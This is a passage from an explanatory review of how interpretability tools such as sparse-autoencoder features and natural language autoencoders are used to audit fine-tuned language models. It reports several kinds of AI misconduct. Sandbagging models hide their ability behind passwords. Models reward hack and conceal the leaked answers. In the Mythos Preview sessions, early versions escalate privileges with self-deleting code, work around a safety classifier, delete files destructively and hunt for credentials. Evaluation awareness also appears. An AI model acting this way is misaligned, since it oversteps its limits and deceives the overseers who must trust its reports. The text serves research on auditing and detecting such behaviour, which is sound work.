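Minder and colleagues saw similar errors in standard crosscoders for models of the Llama 3 family. If Blackwell and Holman's crosscoder used the standard penalty, some of their 15 features may have existed in the original model. That would undermine the claim that fine-tuning had built a feature for contractions, but it would not change the finding that removing feature 10347 barely affected the predictions.

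### Choosing features by attribution

An auditor can also select features without asking whether they are new. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), using two models that misbehaved in only some of their answers. One had emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

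In OpenAI's earlier method, researchers compared a misbehaving model with a well-behaved one and selected the features whose activations differed most. They then steered with each selected feature to see whether it affected the behaviour. Steering with every feature in a dictionary of about 2 million would have taken too much compute, so they never tested any influential feature that the activation comparison missed.

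Attribution instead estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let L be the log-loss of the answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. Let x be the activation at one token of the prompt, x̄ the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of L with respect to x. The attribution of feature i is

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

The right-hand factor measures how far the activation lies above its average along the feature's direction, dᵢ. The left-hand factor, with its minus sign, measures how much a small increase along dᵢ would raise the probability of the answer. Their product estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the researcher replaced the activation's value along dᵢ with its average.

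Suppose feature A is 4 units above its average but has a gradient of only −0.01, so its attribution is 0.04. Feature B is 0.5 units above its average and has a gradient of −0.4, so its attribution is 0.2. Comparing activations would rank A first, although B contributes five times as much to the answer by this estimate.

The researchers sampled a bad answer and a good one to the same prompt, and subtracted the good answer's attribution from the bad one's. The model had processed the same prompt both times, so x was identical and only the gradients differed:

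difference = −((g(bad) − g(good)) · dᵢ)((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

This method picks out features in the prompt's activations that make the bad answer more likely relative to the good one, and an auditor needs only the suspect model to use it. The researchers averaged the differences over 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, and kept the 100 features with the largest values.

In both cases, more of these features could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than among the 100 chosen by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Fine-tuning can change a feature's activation for many reasons, and a large change needn't affect the behaviour under study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activation comparison to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes more behaviours at once.

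Part of attribution's advantage comes from the steering test itself. Steering works well when the output is sensitive to a feature, and attribution uses the gradient to select for that sensitivity. The result is good evidence that attribution finds features that can control the behaviour, but steering can't establish that the model used them. Attribution comes closer to measuring use because it also requires the feature to be active on the prompt.

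Attribution gives only a straight-line approximation of the effect of removing a feature. If the model's response has levelled off at the feature's current value, the gradient is close to zero, and attribution will miss a feature whose removal would change the answer. Sarkar and Deka's similar estimate agreed poorly with the measured effects of removal, so an auditor should use attribution to draw up a shortlist and then test the features on it by removing them.

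### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both of OpenAI's cases. It also steered a well-behaved model most strongly towards either problem, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The feature's label would not have led an auditor to either behaviour. GPT-5 read its top-activating passages and described them as long political arguments about policy, government and ideological conflict. The logit lens instead showed words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". When the researchers steered with the feature, GPT-5 described the output as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, so they named the feature "provocative". None of these descriptions mentions bad health advice or excessive agreement with a user.

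An auditor who searched the dictionary for "flattery" or "medical misinformation" would probably have missed the provocative feature, while a search of the Marcus model for "contractions" would have found 10347 at once. But the two features were tested differently. Removing 10347 had little effect on the tuned model's predictions, whereas the 53% and 40% come from amplifying the provocative feature in a model that did not misbehave. Those percentages show how strongly the feature can control the behaviour, not how much of the original misbehaviour it caused.

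### Removing persona features together

Removal tests on smaller models support the view that existing features can drive emergent misalignment. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They trained their SAEs on the models as they were before this fine-tuning, so they were looking for existing features that had become stronger. From the 200 features that had shifted most at one layer of each model, they picked 10 related to misalignment, using labels, steering effects and their own judgement. The labels included manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains.

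The researchers then set all 10 features to zero together and sampled 64 answers to each of eight general questions. The answers stayed coherent, and the rate of misaligned answers fell significantly in both models, but not to zero, so other parts of the models also contributed. This is better evidence than steering alone that the models use these features, because it removes activity the misaligned models produced themselves. Removing 10 unrelated features of similar strength would show how specific the effect is.

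The experiment also shows why an increase in these features is not enough to identify a misaligned model. In Llama, the same 10 features rose surprisingly strongly after fine-tuning on good data, though less than after fine-tuning on bad advice. An auditor who compared the model trained on good data only with the original model would have seen features for manipulation and "evil" personas grow stronger.

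## Audit trials with planted behaviours and company reviews

The persona features that grew stronger in a harmlessly tuned Llama model show how an on-topic feature could mislead an auditor. Trials with planted behaviours can test whether this happens in practice, because the organisers know what they trained each model to do and can check the auditor's answer against it.

### The AuditBench trials

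Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. Half learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. To discourage confessions, the researchers either fine-tuned the models on rewritten answers that revealed nothing or used KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions.

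The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the default configuration, the agent could only chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted 10 guesses, and a language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each suspect model 16 times in each configuration.

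Sheshadri and colleagues expected the SAE tool's common-theme filter to remove noise, but it keeps features that share a theme, whether or not they affect the answer. The filter could drop a feature that strongly affects the answer but fits no theme. It might have dropped the "provocative" feature that OpenAI found by attribution, for example. It would also keep a feature that the model does not use if the neighbouring features were on the same topic.

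SAEs gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools each had a second language model write many varied prompts, and none used activations. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the tool that had the model complete raw text, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's messages, and 51.6% with the one that chose the first words of its answer. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped most on models trained on documents without KTO, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points.

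SAEs did best on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the SAE tool identified it in 8. The tool surfaced features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. On the same model, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation) identified it in 14 runs, and two of the tools that generate prompts did so in 15.

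This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while designing their tools, and they chose it to illustrate a success. Eight in 16 therefore probably overestimates how well an SAE would perform on an unfamiliar model.

An agent can miss a planted behaviour even when the SAE tool surfaces a directly relevant feature, as happened with a model outside that set. The model was made to write code that contained the expected test answers and present it as a complete solution. The tool surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never probed for hardcoded answers.

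AuditBench did not test whether the models used the features that the SAE tool surfaced. The regulation features may have helped produce the biased answers, or they may only have tracked the subject of the training documents, and the agent could have succeeded in either case.

The scoring also hides false alarms. The agent needed only one correct guess out of 10, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the trials can't show how often an on-topic feature would lead an auditor to report a problem in a sound model.

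The audit trials show that false leads waste an auditor's effort. One tool steered the suspect model towards honesty, and the steered model often admitted to misalignment it did not have. The auditing agent pursued these admissions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries from Petri, an automated tester. Runs that read the summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as default runs, and half of these runs spent their questions on hypotheses taken from Petri. Neither tool relies on SAE features, but an idle feature could divert an agent in the same way.

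### A trial with innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) counted false alarms in a trial of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing one's true capabilities during a test. A red team fine-tuned five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a blue team of auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed Cedar and accused all three benign models of sandbagging.

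The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which the red team had tuned from that model. Some of the strongest features on the tests had suspicious-looking labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. These features appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned step-by-step reasoning.

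Feature 17006 was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, it was considerably more active on the tests than in ordinary chats, and this difference was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with the password. The difference arose partly because the feature was unusually weak in Cedar's ordinary chats. Its absolute level in Cedar was not generally high, and it exceeded the other models' levels only after the researchers shifted Cedar's values to correct for this weakness. The blue team could not have made that comparison because it had no access to the original or unlocked models. The feature was also absent from the list of top features that an auditor would read first, and its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging.

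The researchers found a stronger warning in the original Llama, which nobody had trained to sandbag. Its top feature on the tests was labelled as explaining why the model can't fulfil an unethical request, although its answers contained no explicit refusals. The feature was not among the top 20 in ordinary chats, so it seemed specific to being tested. An auditor who saw this in a suspect model might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

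Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. All of their SAE evidence is correlational. For stronger evidence, they recommend ablating suspicious features or steering with them, then checking whether test performance changes. Cedar would suit this test well because its full ability can be measured by using the password. If feature 17006 helps to lower Cedar's scores, ablating it should raise them towards the scores Cedar gets with the password.

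### The case for using features only as leads

Despite these problems, an auditor can still use features, but only as leads. On this view, a feature suggests what to ask, and the auditor then tests the suspicion against the model's behaviour. An idle feature wastes some questions but does not produce a false finding, and it can still work as a detector without being part of the mechanism. In the anti-regulation case, for example, the auditor's conclusion rested on the biased answers, so it would stand even if every regulation feature were idle.

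Even a badly labelled signal can be a useful lead. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a probe for "feeling bored" that unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking. The model was working in a code repository whose history contained the reference solution. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged the solution and decided to exploit it, but its final report did not mention this. The transcript established what had happened, so the finding did not depend on whether the boredom direction influenced the model's behaviour.

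This argument assumes that the auditor can make the behaviour appear and recognise it when it does. The first assumption becomes weak when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in 1,000 relevant prompts. The chance that an auditor sees nothing wrong in 300 prompts is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

It takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. After 300 clean answers the suspicion is almost as strong as before, and the auditor has to decide how much weight to give the feature itself as evidence.

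The auditor may also read features on prompts that don't contain the trigger. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to users who were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

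Sandbagging violates the second assumption, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, and the blue team could not tell deliberate errors from honest ones by reading its answers.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the suspect models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But this behavioural method sometimes raised benign models' scores too, so it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

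When behaviour can't settle the question, the value of a suspicious feature depends on how often it appears in innocent models. Suppose 10% of suspect models are sandbagging, and the feature is prominent in 80% of those and in 50% of benign models. The probability that a model with the feature is sandbagging is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

The feature raises the probability only from 10% to 15%. If it were prominent in 5% of benign models, the probability would rise to 64%. Neither trial measured this rate for SAE features. Judging by the refusal feature in the original Llama, the rate may be too high to ignore.

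### Natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6

Companies that review a new model before release have no list of planted behaviours to check their findings against, so they have to corroborate each finding in another way. Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6 did this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method.

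An NLA replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths with written text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V takes an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the explanation and tries to recover the activation:

z = V(h), ĥ = R(z)

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

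As with an SAE, an NLA's training objective does not refer to the model's output, so an accurate explanation is evidence only of association. NLAs also invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

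One investigation examined why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the explanations had referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

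This is a good example of a lead that other evidence confirmed. The training data explains how the habit could have arisen, but it does not show that the model used its internal representation of Russian to choose its language. The researchers did not report editing that representation, so the evidence about the activation is still correlational.

Another case came closer to showing that the model used the information that the explanations described. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that stored result.

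To check this, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features contribute to an output. By this estimate, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the problem, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. This is evidence about the model's computation on a natural input, but it is an estimate. Removing the first feature would have tested its effect directly.

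The explanations in this case also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore inferred that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The timing supports that interpretation, but an auditor who had searched all the explanations for "deception" without checking where it appeared might have raised a false alarm about a hidden intention.

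### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Researchers can also use an NLA to edit activations. They change some words in an explanation, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and take the difference Δ. They then add Δ to the model's activation at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

In one experiment, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edited words did not name odd numbers, so this is better evidence than steering that promotes the words in the explanation. But it shows only that adding the vector can change the model's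 behaviour, and that behaviour was so sensitive to small details that the experiment apparently did not replicate on Anthropic's public service.

A test with a poem shows the difference between control and sufficiency. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Steering with an explanation rewritten around "mouse" succeeded about half the time, but replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited explanation did not change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan. The plan in Opus 4.6 may matter at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, so the failed replacement does not show that the model ignores the plan.

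### A belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Behaviour may not reveal it, since a model can suspect a test without saying so or acting differently. They examined explanations of the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation clearly referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

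For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They then made the test prompts more realistic, which should have reduced the model's evaluation awareness. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they edited, though several differences were within the noise. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction.

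These checks support the claim that the explanations track evaluation awareness, but an intervention is needed to show how that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic ran one on an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing directions related to tests, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, which is evidence that the directions influence those behaviours, but it had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

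NLAs also did better than SAEs in a trial with a planted behaviour. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Agents with an NLA could identify this underlying motive without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They surfaced features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. As in AuditBench, the auditor had relevant features but lacked the right hypothesis.

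### Features for concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview relied more heavily on SAE features. The review's most worrying examples were two rare sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

In the first session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with higher privileges and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, an explanation Anthropic calls technically plausible. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active while the model wrote and ran the code. An early form of NLA generated the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

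In the second session, the model had instructions not to read the answer to its task, but one of its search queries accidentally returned it. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, but features for cheating were active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

The feature evidence in both sessions is correlational, but it matters more in the first. In the second, the model wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the text alone is strong evidence of concealment. In the first, the model had described its plan as "sneaky", but an innocent explanation for the self-removing code remained possible, so the case for concealment depends much more on the features and the NLA. These are two readouts of the same activations, and even if both indicate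 that concealment is represented, that doesn't show it was the reason for the deletion.

Another episode shows that a feature's label can suggest the wrong intention. A safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the NLA described the model as considering its approach legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

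### Steering experiments on Mythos Preview

For destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete, Anthropic tested for causes as well as associations. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times while they steered it. The steering vectors included some for emotions, which Anthropic had derived from stories about characters who feel those emotions, and some for personality traits.

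Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. These results are evidence of both association and control, which makes them more persuasive than steering alone, but they don't show how much of the destructive behaviour depended on natural changes in the vectors' activity.

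An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" had less predictable effects. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials that it had not been given. Pushing the feature down reduced this behaviour because the model worked on the task by ordinary means, but pushing it up also did so because the model began to refuse. In some other settings, a moderate push increased the misconduct and a stronger one suppressed it. An auditor who tested only one direction or strength could have concluded that the feature promotes misconduct or that it suppresses it, depending on the test.

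Anthropic also compared features across stages of training and found that the effects of individual features often changed. It found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation had changed and the feature's effect under steering. A sharp rise in a feature's activation after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the feature causes a new behaviour, even in a large production model.

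### Peiris's rival interpretation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, disputes what the emotion vectors represent. The model may have internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour, or it may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether someone is watching, and complete the pattern that usually follows. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a vector derived from emotional stories would track both.

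The dispute matters for monitoring because, if the vectors are only proxies, an emotion monitor will work where the situation has a typical emotional tone and may fail elsewhere. The 171 emotion vectors also cover only part of activation space, and an emotion probe cannot detect a direction at right angles to all of them.

Peiris's best evidence is that "paranoia" and "perfectionist" have the same effect on destructive actions. One is an emotion and the other a personality trait, but both could put the model into a careful, risk-aware mode. Peiris also discusses episodes in which a "desperation" vector rose while the model struggled with a task and fell when it found a way forward, even if that was a reward hack. On the situational interpretation, the vector fell because the model now had an option.

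Peiris also makes a weaker argument, based on earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering towards desperation increased reward hacking without making the model sound desperate. Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation is not the cause. But a direction can affect a decision without affecting the tone of the text, so the result does not distinguish the emotional account from the situational one. The situational account can also be made to fit many results after the fact, a fault that Peiris finds in the emotional account.

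Peiris also points out that Anthropic did not report the same tools for every kind of episode. The table shows what kind of evidence each tool provided.

| Episodes | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Verbalised activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive and overreaching actions | Association and control | Association and control | Association |
| Cover-ups | Not reported | Association | Association |
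| Failed tasks that led to reward hacking | Association | Not reported | Not reported |

Peiris proposes filling the gaps, first by running the emotion probes on the cover-ups. Peiris argues that if the probes' readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, the structure that matters for alignment lies outside the emotion vectors. This would be an easy and useful test of whether an emotion monitor would miss such episodes. It could not show which representation the model used, because the model may not be using an active concealment feature either.

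Peiris's second test has a similar limit. It checks whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises or at the same time, which Peiris would count as evidence that desperation is only a correlate. But an earlier feature could cause desperation, which could then cause the hack. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would require interventions.

### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

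The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cautions more explicitly that an NLA explanation alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one example, the model stopped producing harmful content while the explanations suggested that it suspected a test. Anthropic says it can't determine from this case whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

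The most complete investigation in the card concerns grader awareness, the model's recognition during training that something will score its work. The investigation used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one released. Researchers used NLAs and found signs of this awareness in many coding transcripts, mostly where the task left room to exploit an AI grader. They checked these findings with directions derived from pairs of prompts, such as one that describes the assistant writing code and another that adds that a grader will score it. The transcripts that the NLAs flagged aligned more closely with these directions.

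SAEs did not detect grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the dictionaries lacked the relevant features or that its method of interpreting them was inadequate. An auditor who relied on SAE labels alone might have wrongly concluded that the model was not thinking about graders.

The researchers then suppressed the directions at every layer, at a strength low enough to keep the output coherent. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following the user's instructions. The part of its training reward that depended on such behaviour also fell, most of all when they suppressed the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting an AI grader. The content of the model's solutions changed little.

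This is evidence of control, and it has some bearing on use because the researchers reduced a signal that was already present and habits that the model already had. However, subtracting a fixed vector at every layer differs from setting the signal to a value it takes naturally. Grader awareness is also unlikely to explain the habits fully. When Anthropic made the training tasks look more like real use, some of these habits changed considerably, while grader awareness fell modestly at most.

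The intervention used directions built from pairs of prompts, not SAE features, so it supports a claim about grader awareness but does not validate any feature's label. It also does not show whether this awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its instructions in general. Anthropic says a direct test would steer towards grader awareness and look for more exploitative behaviour, but it did not run one.

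In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

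## Verification standards for audits of fine-tuned models

Anthropic's study of grader awareness used three kinds of evidence: explanations that suggested where to look, directions that tracked the awareness, and edits that changed the model's behavior. Each kind supports a different claim about a model. An audit report is misleading when its claims go beyond what its tests can support, so the auditor should decide which claim to make before choosing a test.

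### What each statement requires

| Statement | Claim | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a lead" | None yet about the behaviour | A repeatable way of finding the feature, and a count of the features searched |
| "This detects the behaviour" | Association | Hit and false-alarm rates on new transcripts, including innocent ones on the same topic |
| "This can change the behaviour" | Control | An edit that changes the behaviour more than equally large random edits do, at several strengths |
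| "The model uses this" | Use | Removal or rescue at natural values, with a larger effect than for matched features |
| "No such mechanism is present" | Absence | A stated limit on the effect, a search of the places where a mechanism could be, and evidence that the search can find one |

An auditor who reports a feature as a lead needs to state how many features were searched, because the best match among 65,000 will look impressive even if it arose by chance. An auditor who uses a feature as a detector needs to test it on harmless transcripts that resemble the ones it is meant to flag. For a "concealment" feature, these might include spy fiction and instructions for deleting old log files. The detector's error rates apply only to the model version and the kind of text on which the auditor measured them.

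The table omits Che and Li's installation test because it measures sufficiency rather than use. For any test, the audit report should name the behaviour, prompts, layer and tokens tested, because the result may not hold for others.

### Why absence is hardest to show

An auditor can show that a mechanism exists with one example, but must rule out every candidate to show that none exists. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) makes this precise for circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a computation. To certify that some circuit of at most k components is enough for a task, a researcher needs only one such circuit, and the work does not depend on how many others there are. To certify that no smaller circuit is enough, the researcher must rule out every smaller circuit. Fifty shortlisted features can form 2⁵⁰ − 1 groups, or about 10¹⁵.

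A test that finds nothing is also ambiguous because, as Lin and Liu (2026) note in *Position*, the model may spread the information over many places. An auditor can therefore support only a bounded statement, such as "Removing these 50 features, singly or in these six groups, changed the rate of concealment by less than 2 percentage points on these prompts." The limit has to come from a confidence interval, because a result that is not significant may reflect too few prompts. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, so tightening the limit from 10 percentage points to 2 takes about 25 times as many prompts.

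The auditor also needs a positive control, such as a copy of the model with a similar behaviour planted in it. If the search misses the planted behaviour, finding nothing in the suspect model is little evidence that the behaviour is absent. Finding the planted behaviour is only moderately reassuring, since it may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Published proposals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association (A correlates with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (changing A would have changed B for this particular input). Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Researchers using the paper's seven-item checklist state what they measured, compare the rung of the evidence with that of the claim, list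 the alternatives they have not ruled out, and say where the claim stops applying.

They also used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers, and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supports. The share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The classification rules put the word "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing paper that used the word would therefore count as overclaiming under the rules but pass the checklist.

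Lin and Liu focus on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For SAE ablation, one such condition is that removing the feature removes the whole concept. They want authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to number their assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if that assumption fails.

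Lin and Liu searched the text of 10 papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. They report the same result for another 30, but they read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they couldn't tell whether the body of each paper had such a section. They accept that authors might fill the section with boilerplate, and propose that reviewers learn to tell real tests from routine statements.

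The online framework Mechanistic Validity organises existing tests and adds no new ones. It grades a claim by its weakest kind of evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page defines five tiers:

| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim with at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than a random control of the same size |
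| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient, specific to the behaviour and consistent across repeats |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated | A complete account within a stated scope |

Of two further verdicts, one is for claims that the evidence contradicts and the other is for claims that it can't distinguish from competing claims. Mechanistic Validity rates typical SAE features between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive" in its *Case Study* of them.

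The framework still has inconsistencies. The *Verdicts* page gives a toy network that does modular arithmetic as an example of "Validated", but *The Five Validity Types*, a page in Mechanistic Validity, states that no published paper has reached that tier. The two pages also rank "Triangulated" and "Mechanistically supported" in opposite orders. An auditor who cites a tier should therefore also list the tests behind it.

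*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a tool instead of a reporting rule. Wu and Che train one dictionary on several reference models and label its features once. For a new model, they fit only a linear decoder from the existing features to the new model's activations. They then train a second dictionary on whatever the first fails to reconstruct, since a planted habit should appear there.

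A test of the method used LoRA to plant three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The top-ranked feature in the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective every time, and an intervention reduced the planted behaviour to zero.

Finding a feature outside the reference models is still a weak sign of trouble. The shared dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained in one new model and 73% in the other, compared with 31–53% in the reference models, so the second dictionary has to cover much ordinary activity. A habit that fine-tuning builds by reweighting common features may not stand out in the second dictionary at all. Wu and Che treat a feature's activity on a prompt as insufficient evidence, and validate features on held-out examples and through interventions.

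The proposals also disagree about what ablation shows. Mechanistic Validity counts a well-controlled ablation as evidence of necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed during the edit. The disagreement is smaller for language models than for patients in a medical trial, because an auditor can rerun the same prompt with and without the edit. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun is enough to settle the counterfactual claim.

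The meaning of "sufficiency" also varies. Che and Li measure it by installation, while the *Verdicts* page calls for ablating everything except the proposed mechanism. The *Case Study* treats amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a form of sufficiency, but Che and Li would call that control.

All four are proposals, and there is no sign yet that a conference, regulator or AI company requires any of them. Lin and Liu address theirs to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three large machine-learning conferences. Che and Li cite both position papers but designed their own tests. So far, researchers have adopted individual checks, such as random controls and held-out data, more often than any complete standard.

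### A protocol in eight steps

An auditor can combine these proposals with the checks from earlier experiments in the following order.

1. Fix the behaviour measure and the shortlist in advance. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes registering the prediction before generating any test data. An auditor who needs to keep revising the shortlist can use the method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), whose error bounds remain valid when a researcher checks results repeatedly and decides when to stop.
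2. Compare each feature with random features and with matched ones. Matched features should be active about as often and as strongly, and the edits to them should be about as large. A random feature that is silent on the test prompts is no control.
3. Rerun the discovery procedure on shuffled labels. The auditor randomly reassigns the labels "misbehaved" and "behaved" among the transcripts, repeats the whole search and records the best score. If none of 99 shuffles matches the real score, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found responses to social emotions in a dead fish.
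4. Test at natural values. Che and Li run these tests only where the natural difference in behaviour is distinguishable from zero. They also read the feature again after each edit, and report no result if its value misses the target by more than a preset tolerance.
5. Ablate groups as well as single features. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the single-feature results, and compare each with a matched group of the same size.
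6. Repeat across seeds and dictionaries. The auditor can vary the prompts, the dictionary's training run and the fine-tuning run, and each tests a different source of instability. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.
7. Confirm the finding on held-out behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a new AI agent with no memory of the original search tests each claimed behaviour on 100 queries, with instructions to try to disprove it.
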